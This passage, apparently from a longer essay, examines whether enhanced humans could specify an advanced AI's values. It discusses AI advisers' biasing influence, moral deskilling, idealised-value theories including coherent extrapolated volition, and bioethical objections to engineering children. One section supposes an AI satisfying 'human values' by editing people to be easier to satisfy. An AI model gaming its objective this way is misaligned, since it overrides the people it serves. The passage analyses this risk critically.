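Five advisers with uncorrelated leanings would reduce the error to 45 per cent of its original size. With a correlation of 0.6, five advisers would reduce it only to 82 per cent, and no number could reduce it below 77 per cent. Systems from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their leanings may well be correlated. Consulting several is still useful, because the official would learn from their disagreements where her answer depends on which system she asks. She could also ask one to defend the hens and another to defend the shoppers, provided they are equally good at arguing.

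Another reply is that a Socratic assistant avoids the problem by leaving the verdict to the user. This removes the most direct influence, which may matter a good deal if people follow recommendations as readily without reasons as with them. But participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also made the final decision themselves, and the chatbots still changed it. An assistant also has to choose its questions. If it always asks about dogs and never about poor families, it will tend to lead people towards barns without recommending anything.

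A government could also test for the adviser's influence by letting a random half of a large panel use it and comparing the two halves' answers. This would not rely on anyone's introspection. Each half would need about 20 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, and more than 60 for a difference of 0.5, so an ordinary committee would be too small. The two halves would also have to avoid discussing the question with each other until they had answered it.

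If people who used the adviser reached different answers from people who did not, the difference would not show which answer was right, as with decisions made on and off a drug. But checking an answer is often easier than reaching one. The people who used the adviser could list the facts and arguments that changed their minds, and the others could check whether the facts were true and whether the arguments still seemed good without a chatbot to defend them.

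### Loss of moral skill

A person who relies on an AI adviser may get worse at moral reasoning through lack of practice. Landes and colleagues call this moral deskilling, a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They argue that the risk is greatest when a machine gives recommendations without reasons, because the user can then act well without understanding why, and will be no wiser if she loses access to the machine. They also think moral skill is valuable in itself. Someone who cares only about a good specification of values could accept some loss of skill if the advice were reliable enough.

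The evidence comes from skills other than moral reasoning. Landes and colleagues cite research that links constant use of satellite navigation to a poorer sense of direction. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues report on doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients were different people at different times, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop.

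AI can also improve people's skills. Professional players of the board game Go played better after they had studied how AI systems play, according to research that Landes and colleagues mention. But Go players can test a new idea by seeing whether it helps them win, and moral reasoning has no comparable test. Studying an AI also doesn't guarantee improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 debaters about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters then used 54 per cent more checkable claims, but they became only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could have been due to chance.

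The loss of skill would matter most if people had to revise an AI's aims later. Officials who had relied on an AI adviser for ten years might be unable to tell whether a proposed change was a mistake, so they might ask the adviser. Writing down their own view and reasons before each consultation would keep them in practice and leave a record of how far the adviser had changed their views.

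## Whether enhanced people would keep the values that matter

Enhancement would alter the brain that holds a person's moral views, whereas an AI adviser can shift those views through conversation. The fidelity premise of the enhancement argument is that the values that matter would survive the alteration. A treatment could change what someone cares about and still satisfy this premise, since people's values also change in ordinary life, often for the better.

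### Three ways to stop caring

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If he found out, he would stop caring about it, but his values would not have changed, because he would still want conscious animals to be happy. Carlsmith's next example involves a discovery about oneself. A woman feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend.

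Other changes go deeper but still happen for reasons. An average utilitarian thinks the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. Suppose she learns her theory implies that adding a happy person to an even happier population makes the world worse. If she then decides to aim for the highest total happiness, she has a new value, but she reached it through an argument she could have followed beforehand.

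Value drift is a change in what someone values that they would not have endorsed beforehand, such as an addict's growing indifference to everything except the drug. The definition uses the earlier person's standards, so drift isn't always bad. Whether a change counts as drift can also depend on how we ask the earlier person about it. A slaveholder might have been appalled to hear that he would one day oppose slavery, yet have accepted the change if he had first listened to the reasons for it.

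Suppose that Mira undergoes a treatment that makes her far more intelligent. A year later she has stopped seeing her friends and says she no longer cares about them. Perhaps she has learned that they only wanted her money, and she would still care about a friend who cared about her. Perhaps she has come to accept an argument that a friend's suffering matters no more than a stranger's. Or the treatment may have dulled her pleasure in company, in which case her values have drifted.

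Asking her wouldn't settle this, because she could sincerely give the same argument for impartiality in the third case as in the second. The order of events would be better evidence. If she lost interest in her friends in March and first heard the argument in June, the argument didn't cause the change. The argument also implies that strangers deserve more of her concern, so if she has become indifferent to her friends and no kinder to anyone else, she has probably drifted. Researchers could also check whether other people who had the treatment lost interest in their friends but gave different reasons.

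Enhancement could change a person's values without acting on her emotions. If talking to her friends came to feel like talking to small children, she might get bored and lose them. This would matter less for specifying an AI's values if she still believed that friendship was one of the best things in life, because she could tell the AI to protect it. But she might mistake her loss of interest for a discovery that friendship was never worth much.

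### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers have tried to define what is good by asking what an improved person would want. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, vividly imagines everyone's experiences, has no personal stake or strong emotion, and is consistent, but is otherwise normal.

Peter Railton's 1986 version concerns what is good for a particular individual. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew all the facts and reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, that makes clear fluids good for him.

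Accounts like these are called ideal adviser theories. They appeal to idealised values, which are what a person or group would value under better conditions. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to two intuitions, that a person's good must have some connection with what could move her and that motives based on full information are better than motives based on mistakes. If these theories worked, they would provide a standard for fidelity. A treatment would be faithful if it brought Mira closer to what a fully informed Mira would want.

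David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser may not reach a single verdict. Some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, and each life would affect how the adviser experienced the next. His example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of life. Someone who has already lived as a film star cannot find out what that is like, because part of it is not knowing the alternatives. If she tried the lives in the opposite order, she might rank them differently. Making her forget each life before starting the next would keep the experiences separate, but she would eventually have to remember and compare them all, and her character at that point could still influence the result.

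*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) criticizes the ideal of a viewpoint from which a person could survey all her possible lives at once. Rosati argues that such a viewpoint may be out of reach, and that anyone who got near it would have changed too much to speak for the person she started as. A monk and a gambler appreciate different things because they have different characters. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have little in common with the shy accountant she was advising, and the accountant could reasonably ask why the adviser's preferences should settle what is good for her.

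Sobel adds that the adviser might see an ordinary life the way most people see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. Railton's wording reduces this risk a little, because the adviser considers what she would want for Lonnie as he is, not for herself. But an adviser who pitied or despised Lonnie could still give bad advice.

These objections are weaker against modest enhancement. Fifty more IQ points would not give Mira full information, and her friends would probably still recognise her. But her verdicts would also have less authority, because the case for listening to an ideal adviser depends on the adviser knowing everything relevant.

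### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on the result. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* distinguishes this from the philosophers' project, which was to say what value is. Yudkowsky wanted a practical way to choose an AI's aims, so a good approximation might be enough for him.

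He explains the idea with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew more, he would ask for box B, so giving him box A would not really help him. An extra week of thinking might likewise lead him to a better plan, and the AI would take that into account.

The AI would also consider what kind of person Fred wishes he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated less. The AI would therefore not count the murder as something Fred wants. Finally, the AI would predict how people would influence one another as they learned and matured together.

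Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction of someone's extrapolated wishes. Spread is high when the wishes are unpredictable, and muddle is high when they contradict each other. Distance is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person's present self. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

He also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

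These rules were provisional, and Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He presents the extrapolation as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace with something better. He admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, and says he could accept that if the result was a good place to live. Arbital's later description, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the proposal only to people who are extremely confident they can make an advanced AI pursue complicated aims.

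### Imagined and actual enhancement

Coherent extrapolated volition would enhance people only in a calculation, so its risks differ from those of a treatment:

| | Extrapolating people's values | Enhancing people |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Everyone, if the AI acts on a wrong prediction | The recipients first, then everyone if they choose an AI's values badly |
| Checking the result | Nobody can compare the prediction with a real person | Others can question and observe the recipients for years |
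| Reversibility | Easy before the AI acts, perhaps impossible afterwards | Easy with a drug that wears off, very hard with a genetic change made before birth |
| What people must specify beforehand | How to extrapolate, whose wishes to include and how to combine them | Which treatment to use, on whom, and with what safeguards |

The last row shows the main advantage of actual enhancement. Scientists who enhanced Mira would not have to define her values, because her own brain would carry them over if all went well. They could also enhance her before anyone knew how to align an advanced AI. Extrapolation needs an AI that already follows a very complicated instruction correctly, so it can't help people build that AI.

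It is hard to check whether enhanced people have kept the values that matter. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and either approve or reject it. But he thinks some part of even a very good future would horrify people today. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing their country in 2000. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. A judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected a society much better than their own.

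Anyone checking Mira's values would have the same difficulty. If her friends approve only new views that resemble her old ones, they will catch drift but also reject anything she has understood better than they do. They can at least ask her to explain herself, and over several years she might persuade them. The Last Judge would have to give a one-word answer without waiting to see how things turned out.

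### When several idealisations disagree

Extrapolating people's values would be easier if those values were stored explicitly. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose program contains the instruction to maximise paperclips. Engineers could make the robot more intelligent and then check that the instruction was still there. He assumes that people have no such instruction, only a mix of partly conflicting desires, habits and beliefs. An idealisation has to form consistent values from this mix, so we cannot judge it by checking whether it left a person's values unchanged.

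Some ways of changing a person's values, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head, plainly don't deserve to count. Carlsmith looks for a principle that would separate these from good ones. The most promising is giving the person full information, but facts alone don't tell someone how to weigh two things she wants for their own sake, and holding all the facts would take a mind vastly larger than a human one. He imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light, which is not conscious, bouncing between tiny mirrors. This version says that the light is "kind of like happiness" and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being understands something precious or has become an alien.

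Another option is to let each person choose the procedure by their present standards. But people are as uncertain about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and they may choose badly, for instance by picking a method that fixes their opinions before they have learned anything. Appealing to what they would choose if they were wiser is circular, like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Approval from someone who has gone through a procedure isn't enough either, because a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

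Carlsmith's clearest example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist must decide whether her idealised self would have read it. Before reading it, she would call its effect brainwashing, and afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes.

An invented calculation shows how two equally careful people could end up disagreeing. Ana is deciding how an AI should rank three aims, and she initially gives welfare a weight of 12, privacy 4 and national glory 2. Two events will change the weight she gives privacy. In one, strangers read her letters for a month, which doubles whatever weight privacy has at the time. In the other, she hears an argument that gives her a new reason to value privacy and adds 3 to its weight.

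experience, then argument: 4 × 2 + 3 = 11

argument, then experience: (4 + 3) × 2 = 14

Ana ranks welfare above privacy in the first case and reverses that ranking in the second. Both versions of her have had the same experience and heard the same argument, and each can defend her ranking. More information of the same kind might make no difference, because they disagree only as a result of whether the experience or the argument came first, and neither order is obviously right.

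*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of a person, starting at different times and developing along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. In Ana's case, averaging the two weights for privacy gives 12.5, just above the weight for welfare, but a vote between the two versions is a tie. The outcome therefore depends on the parliament's rules, which someone has to choose. A similar difficulty arises between people. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) asks how to combine the rankings of ideal advisers who still disagree.

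The two versions do agree that national glory comes last. Carlsmith accepts that idealisations may agree to this extent, and doubts that many of his possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. If nearly all of them reject an aim, he has good reason to reject it now. Where they disagree, he concludes that a person can treat these imagined selves as advisers but must decide for herself which of them to trust. That may be good advice for an individual, but it leaves a problem for value specification, because Ana would be deciding for everyone else too.

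One reply is to improve people in small steps, each of which they approve beforehand. The early steps are easy to judge, because almost anyone would rather make an important decision rested than exhausted. Later steps are harder, and small losses can add up. If Mira has 40 treatments that each reduce her attachment to her friends by 5 per cent, she may think each loss too small to worry about, but she ends up with 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, of her original attachment. To notice this, she would need to compare herself with the person she was before the first treatment as well as before the latest one.

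Another reply is that people have nothing to lose by trusting reflection. If all good procedures lead to the same values, people who reflect will reach the right answer, and if the procedures disagree, no answer is more correct than another. This reply is reasonable for someone who has hardly begun to form her views. But someone with firm convictions might give up a cause she would have fought for and end up with values she holds only because she happened to read certain books in a certain order.

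### The dispute over real people

Supporters of enhancement can avoid some of these puzzles by proposing only modest changes. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that modestly enhanced people would keep ordinary human motives, and Benson-Tilsen adds further reasons in a discussion of his methods for raising intelligence. He argues that an enhanced person would still have had a childhood and would have a human body, that skull size limits how powerful one brain can become, and that people can change their own thinking only so far by reflecting on it. Scientists could also increase the number of favourable genetic variants or implanted connections gradually and observe the effects.

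Critics reply that enhancing people raises the alignment problem again. The hard part of making a safe AI is increasing its intelligence while keeping its aims the same, and nobody has a general method for doing that with a brain either. Some add that if humans can become more intelligent without damage to their values, an AI should be able to as well. Supporters answer that the starting points differ, because most humans already care about other people, whereas a language model may only sound as if it does.

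That answer is convincing for changes within the normal human range. Very intelligent people alive today seem to have much the same attachments as everyone else, so high intelligence doesn't by itself destroy them. The answer is less convincing for brains unlike any that have existed. One critic of Benson-Tilsen's plans described experiments in which mice given extra brain cells grew larger, disordered brains and became unusually aggressive and antisocial. Benson-Tilsen agrees that extreme changes are dangerous, which is one reason he aims for seven or eight standard deviations above average instead of as many as possible. He says people six standard deviations above average have existed, so seven would be a small step beyond them. But on a bell curve, only about eight people alive today would be six standard deviations above average, too few to show how such intelligence usually affects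 someone's values.

Methods that start with embryos raise a different problem. A child whose parents chose her genes has no values from before the enhancement, so nobody could check whether her values had changed, as they could with Mira. We could only ask whether her generation had kept enough of its parents' values, and every generation rejects some of them. Her parents might not be able to tell whether she disagreed with them because of her genes, her upbringing or a good argument.

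*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a forum post about connecting brains to computers, is more optimistic. It argues that people can observe their own minds, so someone whose introspection improved along with their intelligence could notice and correct unwanted changes. For example, someone with depression wants to enjoy things again but doesn't know how. She might succeed if she understood her brain better and had the tools to adjust it.

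The post also describes a patient who discovered that pressing a button to stimulate an electrode in her brain gave her erotic pleasure. She pressed it so often that she neglected her other obligations. She presumably knew what she was doing, so introspection was not enough to stop her. The post argues that traps like this are less dangerous than they look because they make people less capable, and that changes that leave someone fully effective, such as a loss of empathy for outsiders, are more worrying. It acknowledges that it offers no tools for traps that nobody can predict.

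Ordinary introspection is also unreliable, as the experiment with switched photographs showed. Better tools might improve on it, but they would also make it easier for people to change themselves. An ambitious person who could examine his guilt and turn it off might do so just when it would have stopped him from doing something wrong.

Readers of the post suggested safeguards that rely less on introspection. A person copied into a computer could leave an earlier version of herself running, with the power to undo changes it disliked. People with biological brains can't do that, but a group could enhance some of its members first and let the others decide whether to continue. Another suggestion was to choose people who had kept promises against their own interests when they expected no reward. The reasoning is that a generally kind person might come to believe it right to replace existing people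 with happier ones, whereas someone who had promised to protect existing people would have a reason to refuse.

Gene editing raises a more basic problem for the fidelity premise, because it could let people choose what human values are. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that psychopathy were almost entirely genetic and affected 3 per cent of people. The other 97 per cent might edit the responsible genes out of the next generation. An AI told to satisfy human values would then no longer have to consider what psychopaths want, and later generations would probably approve. Their approval would be weak evidence that the decision was right, because the edit would have removed the people most likely to object.

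Parents or governments could go on to edit traits that most people share. They might want to weaken the tendency to see wartime enemies as less than human, but a country that removed it completely might lose a war against one that kept it, so they might prefer people who dehumanised only those who had done it first. Benson-Tilsen suggests comparing genomes to find variants that make people sociopaths and selecting against them, though not too strongly. He calls the idea "icky" and urges great caution, but asks whether the forces that now shape people's values are so good. If they aren't, keeping people's values as they are by leaving the genes alone is not automatically the neutral choice.

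An AI with the aim of satisfying human values could exploit this freedom by making people easier to satisfy. One proposed remedy is to penalise futures in which people's values have moved far from today's:

score = satisfaction − λ × distance from present values

λ sets the penalty for each unit of distance from people's current values. Suppose people as they are would reach a satisfaction of 80, while people edited to want nothing but virtual reality would reach 100 at a distance of 5. The AI leaves people alone only if λ is greater than 4. Now suppose the same rule had been applied in 1800, when keeping slavery scored 70 and abolishing it would have scored 100 at a distance of 10. The rule would have kept slavery for any λ above 3. The numbers are invented, but in this example every penalty large enough to prevent the edit would also have prevented abolition. To allow abolition and forbid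 the edit, whoever wrote the rule would have to say which changes in human values are improvements.

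## Objections from bioethics

Even if enhancement preserved the values that matter, it could still be wrong to enhance people. The permissibility premise is that there is an ethical way to do it. One acceptable method is enough to make the premise true, so an objection to engineering embryos doesn't refute it, because giving drugs to adult volunteers might still be acceptable. But the least controversial methods also have the smallest effects. Existing drugs add two or three IQ points at most, whereas an engineered genome might in theory add 50. The premise supports the argument for enhancement only if an acceptable method is also powerful enough to make a difference.

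Most of the objections concern children. Suppose a programme assembles a genome for very high intelligence, and a girl called Lena is born with it in 2036. The organisers hope she will grow up to help specify the values of an advanced AI.

### Consent and safety

Adults may accept serious risks for other people's benefit. A kidney donor has major surgery that does nothing for her own health, and doctors agree to it because she understands the danger and can refuse. An adult who volunteered for an experimental change to her brain would be in a similar position, although nobody could tell the first volunteers how large the risk was. But her consent would cover only the risks to herself. If the treatment left her overconfident and she gave an AI bad aims, people who had never consented would suffer the consequences.

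Lena cannot consent at all. The argument against creating her in this way has three premises:

1. It is wrong to expose someone to a serious risk without her consent, unless the alternative would probably be worse for her.
2. An embryo cannot consent.
3. Engineering a genome for intelligence is seriously risky, and an ordinary genome would not be worse for the child.

The third premise depends on the state of the technology. No child consents to ordinary conception either, and about 3 per cent of babies have a major birth defect. If engineering became safer than that, the argument would fail. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that the baby can't consent, but adds that scientists could also give it genes for exceptional health and sanity. However, a low genetic risk of schizophrenia, for example, would be little help if the procedure itself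 harmed the child because its cells picked up the wrong chemical marks in a laboratory dish.

Another reply uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Without this programme, Lena's parents would have had a different child or none, so she can't complain that the organisers made her worse off unless her life is so bad that it would have been better never to exist. The reply doesn't excuse editing an embryo that would have developed anyway. It also excuses too much, because it would clear a couple who knowingly conceived a child with a painful disease when they could have waited a month and had a healthy one.

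High stakes can affect how much risk is allowed. American research rules normally limit the risk children may face in studies that offer them no direct benefit. But the health secretary, after consulting experts, can approve a study that exceeds those limits if it addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. Human extinction would qualify, but the organisers would still have to show that creating Lena had a reasonable chance of helping to prevent it, and that they had kept the risk to her as low as they could.

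### What science and the law allow

Scientists can now edit embryos more precisely than they could a few years ago. The older CRISPR-Cas9 technique cuts both strands of the DNA, which can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a chromosome. Base editing changes a single letter instead. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports on two teams that used it on human embryos and found less risk of chromosome damage. Both teams still found some unintended edits, as well as mosaicism, in which the intended edit reaches only some of an embryo's cells.

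Mosaicism is hard to rule out in an embryo that someone wants to implant. Technicians can remove and test a few cells, but the rest may be different, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) calls this a major unresolved obstacle. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist whom Hunt interviewed, points out that researchers can't run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and child.

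These problems would be much worse for intelligence than for a single-gene disease. If Lena's genome needed 500 edits, and each had a 99 per cent chance of causing no unintended change, the chance of no unintended change at all would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. Selecting whole chromosomes would avoid most of these errors, but not the problem of the chemical marks.

Three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) says that nobody should proceed without safety data from several generations of non-human primates. Macaques take about four years to reach breeding age, so three generations would take at least 12 years. Even if the moratorium ended on schedule in 2035 and Lena were conceived at once, she would not turn 20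 until 2056.

The law is stricter still. No country explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University, and many forbid it:

- In Japan, a law that the government promulgated on 24 July 2026 bans implanting edited embryos in principle. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026) gives the reason that editing may cause unpredictable genetic changes and seriously affect human development. Most of the law takes effect in July 2027, and offenders face up to ten years in prison, as Jiji Press's *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports.
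- In the United Kingdom, the law prohibits any clinical use of inheritable changes. MRC's *Genome editing in human cells*, an official page updated in February 2026, explains that scientists may study embryos for up to 14 days with a licence.
- In the United States, Congress has blocked the usual route to a clinical trial. Under the spending act for the 2026 fiscal year, in the text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2025), the Food and Drug Administration may not even acknowledge an application for research that involves embryos with heritable modifications. Congress has to renew this provision each year. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, report that the bill for 2027 repeats it.
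- In South Africa, the position is unsettled. The national ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected.

Benson-Tilsen's alternatives to editing might fall outside some of these laws. Chromosome selection, for example, doesn't edit DNA, so a court would have to decide whether the result counts as a "heritable genetic modification" under American law. Japan's definition is wider and can include techniques that affect gene expression through substances other than DNA, if the government lists them. It might therefore cover the work on chemical marks that Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck.

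The laws against making gene-edited babies might change. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that a New York start-up, Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits of editing embryos can outweigh the risks, but the company is working on genes that cause disease. The strongest medical case for editing concerns the very few couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disorder, since other couples can test their embryos and choose a healthy one. That case doesn't extend to intelligence. Even the American academies that were willing in 2017 to consider heritable editing wanted to reserve it for serious conditions, and the committee's co-chair summed up the position as "No enhancement" (KEDT, *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK*, 2017).

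A ban doesn't prove that something is wrong, and legislators could repeal these laws if they decided that enhancement was necessary. Until then, a programme to create children like Lena would have to operate illegally or in secret, without the outside scrutiny that a risky experiment on children most needs.

### Creating a child for a task

Even if the programme were safe, it might be wrong to create Lena for a purpose. Benson-Tilsen's stated purpose is to create humans who can "navigate the creation of AGI". Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. A critic can argue that the organisers treat Lena merely as a means because they choose her genes for what she can do for other people, and that the programme therefore wrongs her even if she is healthy and happy.

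The argument's weak step is its claim that Lena would be used "merely" as a means. Parents have always had children partly for other reasons, such as to help on the farm, inherit a business or keep an older child company. British law allows parents to select an embryo whose tissue matches a sick sibling's, so that the new baby's umbilical cord blood can treat the older child. Most people don't think these parents have used the second child merely as a means if they also love her for her own sake. Lena's parents could love her in the same way, and she could become a musician if she liked.

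A child created to do this research must be really free to refuse it, so the programme would have to create many more children than it needs. If it needs 50 researchers and creates only 50 children, every refusal is a serious loss and the adults will be tempted to pressure the children. If one child in ten would choose the work without pressure, the programme would have to create 500 children and expose all of them to the risks of the procedure. The 450 who chose other work would have genomes that strangers selected for a purpose the children didn't share.

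It is also hard to know what to tell children created for such a programme. A girl of 12 who learns that humanity may die out if she chooses the cello over the programme's work is under enormous pressure, even if nobody threatens her. If the adults hide the purpose from her, they are deceiving her about why she exists. The best approach is probably to tell her the truth gradually, give her the same education whatever she decides, and keep the people who run the programme from controlling her home or her money.

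Lena's task might also disappear. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that rapid progress in genetic enhancement would make each year's enhanced children obsolete. Children born in 2046 might have better genomes than Lena's, and an AI might surpass all of them, Lena included, before she finished school. Someone whose parents wanted a child as well as a researcher could live with that more easily than someone who had heard since infancy that she was born to save the world.

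If the danger is real, Lena has a stake in the project, because she would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. This makes it easier to see her as one of the people the programme is for, but it doesn't entitle anyone to make her do the work.

### Habermas on being designed by others

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas focuses more on how a child will be able to see herself than on how her parents treat her. He argues that people need to see themselves as authors of their own lives and as equals of those who brought them up. A girl who rejects her parents' ambitions can argue with them and, as an adult, reinterpret her childhood, but she can't respond in these ways to genes they chose for her. If she discovers that someone chose her abilities to suit a plan, she may wonder whether her love of hard problems is her own or part of the design. Her relationship with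 her designers is also permanently unequal, because they chose her genes and she can never choose theirs.

Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because we can safely assume that the future person would agree. He doesn't think parents can assume this about talents. A gift for mathematics might be a burden to someone whose family expected her to use it.

One reply is that nobody chooses her own genome, whether it comes from chance or from her parents' decision. Habermas would answer that a genome produced by chance doesn't reflect anyone's plans for her. That difference matters psychologically, but how much it matters depends on what the designers chose. Intelligence is useful to a doctor, a novelist or a thief, so it leaves more lives open than it closes. Upbringing can be much more restrictive. A boy whose father makes him practise the violin for six hours a day from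 the age of four can't undo that childhood by objecting to it later.

This reply would fail if the programme also engineered Lena's motives. The organisers might want her to be patient, conscientious and deeply worried about the future, since high intelligence alone seldom leads people to work on AI risk. But they would then have chosen genes that made her less likely to refuse to join them, so they could no longer cite her freedom to refuse as proof that they respected her. Selecting mildly against cruelty is easier to defend, since almost any life goes better without cruelty.

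The stakes don't refute Habermas's objection, because a person can be necessary to everyone's survival and still feel that she isn't the author of her own life. At most, the stakes could justify the harm to her.

### Sandel's objection to mastery

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects mainly to the attitude of parents who design their children. He doesn't base the objection on the child's autonomy, because he agrees that nobody chooses her own genes. He argues that parents should appreciate their children as gifts, and that good parents are open to what they didn't choose. He thinks genetic enhancement expresses a drive to master the mystery of birth, which is a vice in the parents even if it does the child no harm.

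He also expects enhancement to harm society. People now regard talent as partly luck, which gives the talented a reason to share what they earn. If talents came from choices, successful people might feel they owed less to others, and parents might be blamed for not enhancing an ordinary child.

Frances Kamm replied to Sandel in 2005 that a bad attitude doesn't always make an act wrong. A doctor who finds a cure because she wants to be famous should still give it to her patients. Kamm also denied that wanting control is bad in itself when the aim is good. Parents already vaccinate their children, straighten their teeth and send them to school, so Sandel needs to explain why one kind of control is care and another is mastery. He tries to distinguish healing, which restores a natural human function, from enhancement, but people can accept a child as she is and still want her to learn more easily.

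The objection only partly fits Lena's case. Parents who join the programme because they fear a catastrophe may not be seeking a perfect child, and they may feel much less in control of events than most people do. But Lena's eventual job would be to help decide what should happen to the world for a very long time, which is far more ambitious than choosing a child's talents. Sandel's warning about mastery applies more strongly to that job. It would favour giving an AI aims that later generations could revise, no matter who chose those aims.

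### The freedom to fall

Harris objects to moral enhancement in particular, for adults as well as children. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made people able to stand firm but free to fall. Harris likewise argues that doing good is a virtue only if one could have done wrong. He thinks changing people's motives directly would remove that possibility, and so would destroy virtue along with vice. He does not object to education on these grounds, because pupils can reject the reasons a teacher offers.

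The second step is the doubtful one. A man who takes a drug that makes him less aggressive can still hit someone who insults him. He just wants to less often, and most people would say the same of somebody who had learned to control his temper. Persson and Savulescu add that people who are already kind are no less free than cruel people. Someone who has no desire to poison her neighbour doesn't lack freedom for that reason.

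Stronger interventions would remove choices. In a 2012 paper, Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind just before he decides to commit murder or another terrible crime. The machine never affects people who don't form such intentions. Savulescu and Persson accept that it would take away a would-be murderer's freedom to murder, but they consider this a small loss compared with the victim's life.

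It hardly matters whether people who specify an AI's values deserve praise for choosing well. But Harris's argument also suggests that they need the freedom to fall so that they can take seriously ideas they find repugnant, some of which may be right. A treatment that left the abolitionists of 1800 unable to act against their strongest moral feelings would have made their horror of interracial marriage permanent. Any moral enhancement for people in Lena's position should therefore leave them able to consider such ideas and act on them.

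Harris says he would not give up freedom even to survive. Few people would agree if the choice were between extinction and a drug that made everyone slightly less violent, especially since extinction would end freedom too. His position is much more attractive if survival requires permanent control of everyone's thoughts. High stakes can justify a limited loss of freedom, but only if the loss would prevent the catastrophe.

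### Compulsory and secret enhancement

Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that if safe moral enhancement existed, it should perhaps be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. If one violent man could kill millions, a programme that reached everyone except him would not remove that danger.

Even compulsory treatment would prevent such a catastrophe only if it worked almost perfectly. Suppose ten people were able and willing to use a terrible weapon, and everyone had to take a drug that had a 90 per cent chance of making each of the ten unwilling. The chance of changing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, leaving a 65 per cent chance that at least one remained willing. To bring this below 1 per cent, the drug would need a success rate of about 99.9 per cent for each person. No known moral enhancement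 is close to that reliable.

Value specification needs much less compulsion, because only a few people would choose the AI's values. A government could make a treatment a condition of the job, as airlines require pilots to pass medical tests, and anyone who objected could do other work. This would be far easier to defend than treating the whole population. But whoever chose the treatment would influence the AI's values, and the committee choosing those values would include no one who objected to the treatment on principle. If the danger came instead from people building AI at home, the argument for treating everyone would return, along with the requirement that the drugs be nearly perfect.

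In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), the philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and that the ethics of public health favours doing it in secret. He argued that people would resist an open programme, and the state would have to track down and punish those who refused. A secret programme would treat everyone alike, reach more people and leave them free to get on with their lives, so he concluded that it would be better for liberty, equality and even autonomy.

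This argument counts only the force that people notice. A woman whose doctor secretly gives her a drug to make her more agreeable has lost control over something important, even if nobody physically forces her to take it. Fluoride is also a poor comparison, because people can find out whether it is in their water, buy bottled water if they object, and vote for candidates who will remove it. Many towns have stopped adding it after public campaigns.

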